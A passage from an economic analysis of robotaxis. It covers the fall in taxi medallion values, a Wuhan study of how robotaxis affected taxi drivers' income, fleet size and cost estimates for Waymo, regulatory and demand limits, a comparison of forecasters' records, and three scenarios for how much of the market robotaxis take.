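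value = yearly rent ÷ (interest rate + yearly rate at which the rent is expected to shrink)

A taxi medallion that earns its owner $30,000 a year after costs would be worth $600,000 at a 5 percent interest rate if rents stayed steady. If buyers came to expect the rent to shrink by 10 percent a year, its value would fall to $200,000 before anyone's income had changed. New York medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and for under $200,000 in 2018. Uber contributed to the fall, but so did easy loans, which had pushed prices far above what a cab's earnings could justify. The owners who suffered most were drivers who had borrowed to buy their own medallions and ended up owing more than the medallions were worth.

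Uber drivers have no medallion to lose. They may have a car loan, but they can sell the car or drive it to another job. In cities with robotaxis, the platforms seem to be in the medallion owner's position, because they collect a fee from every driver and must accept less when riders have alternatives. In San Francisco, the platforms' fee has roughly halved, and most drivers have not had to bear the loss.

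Uber brought in new riders while driving a taxi slowly became less worthwhile, and the fall in trips per hour in Gridwise's records looks like an early and much milder version of that decline. But Uber usually undercut taxis, whereas Waymo has mostly charged more than Uber, so it has taken only the riders who are willing to pay extra.

Jobs are the biggest difference. A taxi driver who couldn't make a living in 2015 could sign up with Uber, and many did. Robotaxi companies need cleaners, mechanics and remote staff, but far fewer of them than the drivers they replace. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that former Lyft drivers have taken such work with Waymo's cars. A robotaxi giving 21 rides a day does about 14 hours of a driver's work, for which drivers would gross around $340. In the worked example, cleaning, maintenance, depot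 space and remote assistance together cost $87 a day, and only part of that is wages.

Quartz adds that a driver in Phoenix spends her earnings there, while Waymo's fares go to its parent company in California. This is right about where the money goes first, but if fares ever fell, Phoenix riders might save money that they could also spend locally.

### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

The most direct estimate of how robotaxis affect taxi drivers' income comes from Wuhan, where Baidu ran its largest service. Economists applied the difference-in-differences method to more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income there. They estimated that the arrival of robotaxis reduced average daily income by 10.9 percent in the short run, about as much as American taxi drivers lost to Uber.

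That effect is surprisingly large for such a small fleet. In 2024 Wuhan had 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars, according to the South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*. Even 1,000 robotaxis would have equaled less than 6 percent of the taxi fleet. If each had been as busy as a taxi and had taken all its passengers from taxis, taxis would still have lost only about half as much as the study found.

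Robotaxis could have hurt drivers in other ways. South China Morning Post quotes a taxi driver who complained that they hold up traffic, and Fortune (2024) reports that residents nicknamed them "silly radishes" for their slow and sometimes baffling driving. Taxi drivers stuck behind one earn less per hour. Baidu's cars may also have worked in the districts where taxis found most of their passengers. But ordinary ride-hailing may have been growing at the same time, in which case the estimated effect of robotaxis includes some of the effect of ride-hailing.

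Baidu's suspension of paid rides across Wuhan in late March 2026 offers a check on the estimate. If robotaxis had cut taxi drivers' income by 10.9 percent, their income should have risen by about 12 percent that spring, after adjusting for the season. The same kind of daily income records would show whether it did.

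## How much of the market robotaxis could take, and how fast

Waymo has taken a noticeable share of ride-hailing in a few cities, but it provides only about 1 percent of rides in the United States. A bigger share would require many more cars, and those cars would have to be allowed and able to operate where robotaxis don't run today.

### How many cars it would take

No company or agency publishes a current count of American ride-hailing trips, so the total must be estimated. Uber gave 1.1 billion rides in the country in 2022, according to its *2021-2022 US Safety Report*. Morgan Stanley puts Uber's share of the market at about 70 percent, according to the stock-trading site Longport. That share would put the 2022 total at about 1.57 billion rides. In Massachusetts, rides rose from 60.6 million in 2022 to 100.5 million in 2025, according to the state's *2025 Rideshare Data Report*. If rides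 grew as fast in the rest of the country, Americans took about 2.6 billion in 2025.

That could be too low. Lyft gives 262 million rides a quarter, and if those were 30 percent of the market, the total would be 3.5 billion a year, though Lyft's count includes other countries. *Google's Waymo seen capturing 10% of U.S. rideshare trips by 2030* (2025) reports that Wells Fargo analysts expect Waymo to give 465 million rides in 2030, or 10 percent of U.S. rideshare trips, which implies a total of 4.65 billion.

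At 21 rides per car per day, the fleet needed is

cars = share × trips per year ÷ (21 × 365)

| Share of US trips | Cars needed, 2.6 billion trips | Cars needed, 4.65 billion trips | Cost in Ojais at $75,000 (a guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34,000 | 61,000 | $2.5–4.5 billion |
| 30% | 102,000 | 182,000 | $7.6–13.6 billion |
| 60% | 204,000 | 364,000 | $15.3–27.3 billion |

Waymo raised $16 billion and borrowed $5 billion in 2026, together enough to buy Ojais for 60 percent of the smaller market. The same fleet would cost about $36 billion in Jaguars. But Waymo spends much of its money on research and on launching in new cities, and if cars last four years, a quarter of the fleet must be replaced every year. For a fleet of 204,000, that means buying 51,000 cars a year, which would cost $3.8 billion in Ojais.

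The table probably understates the number of cars needed, because Waymo's rides are short. Uber's American trips averaged about 9.4 miles in 2022. If that figure includes the drive to the pickup, the comparable figure for Waymo in California is about 5.4 miles. A car that drives 170 miles a day could give about 14 Uber-length rides, so the fleet would have to be 50% larger. Longer trips use faster roads, which would offset some of the increase. At high market shares, though, the last cars added would work only at rush hour and give far fewer than 21 rides a day.

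### Waymo's targets and its progress

Waymo had about 2,500 cars in November 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility (2025), and 4,488 a year later. That is an increase of 80 percent, or about 170 cars a month. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo looks almost certain to miss the first target. To reach the second, it would have to add about 1,200 cars a month, seven times its recent pace.

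Waymo will probably miss its ride target too. In February 2026, when it was giving roughly 400,000 paid rides a week, Mawakana said it would pass a million a week in the United States by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). In September it was giving about 650,000, if its cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California. To reach a million with 4,488 cars, each would have to give 32 rides a day, and even in that record month the California cars gave only 24. At 21 rides a day, the September estimate, Waymo would need about 6,800 cars. The 8,000 it planned would have been enough, so the shortfall in rides is largely due to the late cars.

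Waymo's ridership in California also grew more slowly than the company must have hoped. Weekly rides reached 330,400 in April, fell over the summer, and didn't pass that level until September. The timing of the slump and recovery fits the freeway pause, which lasted from late May to the end of July. The average ride also got longer again, from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third.

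The pause can't be the whole explanation, because growth was already slowing in the first quarter, according to Hubbard. Summer may also be a weak season, but 2025 is a poor guide because protests in Los Angeles held down ridership that summer. This also makes some growth since 2025 look stronger. September's rides were up 50 percent from a year earlier but only 8 percent from April, a pace of about 20 percent a year. The November freeway ban could easily cause a second slump.

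Waymo will therefore need new cities and wider service areas for most of its growth. It opened Dallas to everyone in August 2026, after serving nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). This increased its territory by about 16 percent from September, and pickups will take longer unless the fleet grows as fast.

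### Limits that money can remove

Americans buy about 16 million vehicles a year, so 51,000 robotaxis would be 0.3 percent of sales. Fitting cars with sensors and computers is slower than building them, but a company can spend money to expand that capacity. Waymo's plant in Mesa, Arizona, which it runs with the car manufacturer Magna, was set up to equip thousands of Jaguars, according to Waymo (2025). Zoox's California factory can make more than 10,000 vehicles a year.

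The Ojai comes from China, and in 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent. If the bare van is worth $30,000 at the border and Waymo pays the full tariff, the extra $30,000 adds 14 cents to each mile. That raises the example Ojai's cost per mile from $1.16 to $1.30, still well below the Jaguar's $1.63. The guessed price of $75,000 may already include the tariff.

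If a depot needs chargers for 13 percent of its fleet, as the Manhattan study found, 204,000 cars would need about 27,000 charging places. These would draw about 650 megawatts on average, roughly the output of one large gas power station. Spread over the whole country, building them would be an ordinary construction job. Neighbours' objections are harder to deal with. Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop charging overnight at two sites after residents complained about the cars' reversing alarms, according to S&P Global Mobility. Waymo can pay for a site further out, but then its cars drive more empty miles.

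Drivers lift suitcases, fold wheelchairs and walk frail passengers to the door. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) cites Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, who points out that removing the driver splits this work among remote operators, customer support and maintenance staff. None of them would be there to push a wheelchair up a ramp. A robotaxi company could send an attendant, but at $24 an hour, a 40-minute job would add $16 to the ride and cancel the saving from removing the driver.

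For some disabled people, robotaxis are already an improvement. Waymo quotes the head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas praising its service for people whose condition stops them driving. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, warns that robotaxis could replace public transport that has to meet stricter accessibility rules. That would leave people who need help getting aboard worse off.

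### Limits that money can't remove

Ride-hailing is concentrated in dense cities, and robotaxis mostly aren't there yet. In 2017 Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami, Philadelphia, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington together had just over a billion rides, according to Statista's *Total ridership of ride sharing services in the Unites States in 2017*. By September 2026 Waymo was serving three of those eight cities and seven of the eleven big but less dense areas on the same list, including Phoenix, Dallas and San Antonio. The places it serves match sunny weather and favorable state law more closely than they match demand.

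Permits explain much of the gap. New York, the largest potential market, has allowed companies to test autonomous cars only with a trained person at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial services outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal a month later. Boston councillors proposed in 2025 that every autonomous vehicle should carry a human safety operator. At the start of 2026 neither Illinois nor Massachusetts had a law that clearly allowed driverless commercial services. Waymo can lobby in all these places, but opponents such as drivers' unions have votes, and a bigger budget doesn't make legislatures act faster.

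Regulators can cut back a robotaxi permit as well as expand it. In California, one state agency approved Waymo's expansion into 18 counties in August 2026, and another banned its cars from the freeways in November.

Federal rules also limit the number of cars that don't meet the safety standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. A company can get an exemption for only 2,500 of them a year, a quarter of what Zoox's factory can make. If each car lasted four years, Zoox could have at most 10,000 at a time, enough for about 3 percent of today's American trips. The federal regulator has been working on looser rules, which would help Zoox and possibly Tesla, whose Cybercab also has no steering wheel.

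Another federal rule, from January 2025, bans connected cars with Chinese-linked software from the 2027 model year and those with Chinese-linked communications hardware from 2030. This effectively keeps Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, Waymo's most experienced rivals, out of the American market. But Waymo's cheaper vehicle, the Ojai van, is also Chinese. Waymo supplies the van's driving software and computers itself, but a stricter rule could stop it importing the van. Waymo could instead use Hyundai's Ioniq 5, under an agreement the companies made in 2024.

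Getting robotaxis to drive in snow and on freeways takes engineering time, which more money can shorten but not eliminate. Waymo has been preparing for winter in Detroit and Minneapolis but has carried few passengers through a real one. Airport service depends on both permission and freeway driving. In August, Waymo was still testing at the terminals of Dallas Love Field and planned to start testing on the city's freeways. Three months later, it stopped all freeway driving.

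Thin demand may be the most permanent limit on robotaxis' market share. A town of 100 square miles where people take 500 rides a day would support 24 robotaxis, at 21 daily rides each. If a third were free at any time, the nearest would be about 1.8 miles away in a straight line, four times as far as in San Francisco, and the operator would still have to run a depot for only 24 cars. A few part-time drivers who live there and park at home would serve the town more cheaply. An operator would have little reason to subsidise such towns.

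Coverage therefore sets a ceiling:

national share = share of US demand inside the operating areas × share of rides won there

Wells Fargo expects Waymo's service areas to cover 57 percent of demand in 2030, up from 9 percent at the end of 2025, and expects Waymo to win 16 percent of the rides in those areas. Together these imply a national share of about 9 percent, close to the bank's forecast of 10. Waymo already has 15 or 16 percent of spending in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, so the forecast growth comes almost entirely from expansion into new areas. At 57 percent coverage, robotaxis would need more than half of the rides in their areas to reach 30 percent nationally, and could not reach 60 percent.

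### What forecasters expect, and why

The forecasters all have commercial interests. Banks such as Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs publish research for clients who trade these companies' shares, and may hope to earn fees when the companies raise money. S&P Global sells forecasts to carmakers and investors. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) gives its American forecast as revenue, so the table converts it into rides, assuming $18 a ride and a market of 4.65 billion trips.

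| Forecaster | Year | Robotaxis' share of US ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo (Waymo only) | 2030 | 10% of trips |
| S&P Global | 2030 | about 10% of trips |
| Goldman Sachs ($19 billion) | 2030 | about 23% of trips |
| Morgan Stanley | 2032 | about 30% of miles |
| S&P Global | around 2041 | 50% ("parity") |

The Goldman and S&P forecasts for 2030 can't both be right. If fares fell by half, Goldman's revenue forecast would require twice as many rides, which would widen the gap with S&P's.

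S&P's forecast depends on price. Quartz reports that S&P expects robotaxi rides to cost over 60 percent less than human-driven rides, which have a median price of $3.25 a mile. According to Gridwise, S&P thinks robotaxis need a price near $1 a mile to be profitable at scale. Waymo's price of $18 for a 4.25-mile ride is $4.24 a mile, which would have to fall by about three quarters to reach $1.

None of the example cars can do that yet. Gridwise's *Autonomous Vehicles Are Transforming Ride-Hailing* says that fleets must cut the empty share of their miles to between 12 and 15 percent, far below Waymo's 48 percent. Even with 15 percent of its miles empty, the Ojai would cost $1.36 per occupied mile. A Cybercab that drove 250 miles a day with 30 percent of them empty would just reach $1.00, with nothing left for profit or research. Costs have fifteen years to fall, but parity in 2041 would require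 a much cheaper service than anyone runs today.

Gridwise has reasons to favor a forecast of slow robotaxi adoption. It collects its records from human drivers and also sells data to the fleets. When it published its report on robotaxi cities, its chief executive, Ryan Green, said human drivers would continue to dominate ride-hailing "for decades to come".

Goldman's cost estimate looks too high for remote supervision and too low for wear on the vehicle, and the two errors largely cancel. Goldman assumes one remote supervisor for every six cars, while Waymo had one for every 43 in February. It puts vehicle wear at about 35 cents a mile in 2025, half the figure for the example Jaguar.

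Morgan Stanley expects Waymo to drive 38 percent of America's autonomous miles in 2032 and Tesla 29 percent, according to Molla's *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032*. Uber and Lyft's apps would carry only about 30 percent of the autonomous trips. How much that hurts them depends on how much robotaxis expand the market. If every robotaxi ride replaced one of theirs, Uber's operating earnings would be 4 percent lower in 2030 and Lyft's 16 percent lower, according to Longport. Wells Fargo assumes that 30 percent of Waymo's rides will be new. That is roughly in line with the extra rides that Shen and YipitData measured, though neither measured exactly that share.

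Worldwide forecasts differ even more. *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Berg Insight, a Swedish market research firm, expects 1.53 million robotaxis in 2036. Goldman expects about 6 million in 2035. S&P Global's car-industry division expects US sales of about 85,000 autonomous vehicles in 2035, half a percent of all car sales, and calls this slow growth. Yet if all of those were robotaxis and sales stayed at that level, the fleet would settle at 340,000 cars, close to what 60 percent of the larger ride-hailing market would need.

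### How earlier forecasts turned out

Company forecasts have a terrible record.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| GM, 2017: Cruise to launch a driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | Cruise postponed the launch, and sold its first driverless rides in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years, giving a million rides a day | About 4,500 cars in November 2026, and under 100,000 rides a day |
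| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides came in June 2025 |
| GM, 2021: Cruise could have $50 billion of revenue by 2030 | GM closed the robotaxi business in 2024 |

Waymo has the same target of 20,000 cars as in 2018, but the deadline is now about seven years later. Tesla has found it easier to make Cybercabs than to put them into service. Production began in April 2026, and Molla reported that finished cars were piling up in June without carrying passengers. Tesla had about 50 operating in Austin when it held its launch event there, according to The Daily Upside's *Uber, Waymo and Tesla Speed Toward Driverless Future*.

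Forecasts by investors and banks have been somewhat better. ARK Invest, whose funds have long held Tesla shares, forecast fares of 35 cents a mile and a market of more than $10 trillion by the early 2030s. Morgan Stanley now expects a $1 trillion market in 2040, according to Chen (2026), in *China’s lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*. Goldman once expected a few million ride-hailing robotaxis worldwide by 2030 and now expects 1 million, but it has raised its forecast of American revenue that year from $7 billion to $19 billion. In June 2025 Wells Fargo expected Waymo to give 18 million rides that year, but by December the total was 14 million, according to eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates* (2025).

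Pessimistic forecasts have been the most accurate so far. S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023) predicted that robotaxis would not be widespread and broadly accessible within a decade. Three years on, that still looks reasonable, though Waymo has since grown from under a million rides a year to about 650,000 a week. Most of the failed forecasts assumed that the software was nearly finished. Waymo's current plans rely on software already in use with paying passengers, so its record from 2018 is a weaker guide to those plans than it looks.

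### Competing with private cars

Ride-hailing may be a smaller market for robotaxis than the trips people now make in other ways. It made up 0.4 percent of American trips in 2022. If robotaxis won 1 percent of all trips from other kinds of travel, they would provide about 3.9 billion rides a year, more than twice the number of ride-hailing trips in 2022. At 21 rides a day per car, this would take about half a million cars.

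The obstacle is that driving is cheap for someone who already owns a car. Goldman puts the full cost of a private car at $0.77 to $1.00 a mile, against more than $2 for ride-hailing. But most of that cost is fixed, and an owner who takes a robotaxi to the shops saves only the fuel and wear. A household gains when it gives up a car entirely, which pays if it drives fewer miles a year than

yearly fixed cost of the car ÷ (robotaxi fare per mile − running cost per mile)

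Suppose a car costs $7,000 a year to own and 20 cents a mile to drive. At Waymo's present fares, replacing it with robotaxis saves money only if it is driven less than about 1,700 miles a year. The threshold rises to 3,900 miles at a fare of $2 a mile and to 8,750 miles at $1. So households would first give up second cars they rarely drive, and at $1 a mile many ordinary households would be tempted to give up a car.

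Goldman's analysts doubt that many people will give up their own cars for robotaxis in the next decade. They argue that equipment cheap enough for $1 robotaxi rides would also be cheap enough to put in private cars, and that people may prefer to own a car that lets them sleep on the way to work. They expect about 3 million of the roughly 300 million vehicles on American roads in 2035 to be autonomous. Commuting is also a problem for robotaxis because so many commuters want a car at the same time, around eight in the morning, and a fleet large enough for that hour would not average 21 rides a day per car.

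*Regulating Robotaxis* describes more potential benefits, including less parking and newer, safer cars. It also warns that cheap rides would draw people away from buses, bicycles and walking, and encourage cities to sprawl.

### Three outcomes

Robotaxis could stay a premium niche, with perhaps 5 to 10 percent of American trips and 20,000 to 60,000 cars. Very little would have to change for this to happen. Waymo would remain the only company with a large driverless fleet, fares would stay near or above Uber's, and freeway bans and missing permits would keep its cars out of New York and Chicago and off most airport trips. Even if Waymo's fleet kept growing at 80 percent a year, it would have about 47,000 cars by late 2030, which is still within the niche range.

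If robotaxis and human drivers end up sharing the market permanently, robotaxis might take about 30 percent of trips with 100,000 to 180,000 cars. To do so, they would have to operate in areas with well over half of national demand, win about half the rides there, and charge no more than Uber. That would probably take at least two or three good suppliers. Motional became another supplier in December 2026, when it began carrying Uber riders in Las Vegas with nobody supervising from inside the car (Leggett, 2026, *Uber and Motional robotaxis go fully driverless in Las Vegas*). Human drivers would keep the rush hours, which are too short to cover the cost of a robotaxi, as well as trips on snowy days, in small towns, and for passengers who need help.

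The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) argues that robotaxis, human drivers and private cars will continue to coexist because they have different costs and do different jobs. Lyft, which funded the research, would benefit from that outcome, but the argument is sound as long as robotaxis remain expensive to leave idle and enough drivers stay to do the work robotaxis don't.

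Robotaxis could replace nearly all taxis and ride-hailing only if almost every limit on them were removed. Cars would have to cost about as much as a Cybercab, run for most of the day and drive on freeways and in snow, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts would have to allow them. Fares would need to be near $1 a mile. Serving 60 percent of trips would take 200,000 to 360,000 cars, and covering the peaks would take many more unless owners lent out their private cars. At its recent growth rate of 80 percent a year, Waymo alone would reach that range by 2033 or 2034, but few companies grow that fast for that long. S&P's date for parity, around 2041, seems more believable, and near-complete replacement would come later.

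In that last case passengers would have the most to fear from a monopoly, because no drivers would be left to undercut it. *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes that regulators act early by letting any qualified company enter, banning contracts that lock in riders or suppliers, and requiring fares that are transparent and the same for every rider. It also recommends that robotaxi companies keep enough cars for an emergency, a service that today's drivers provide without being asked.
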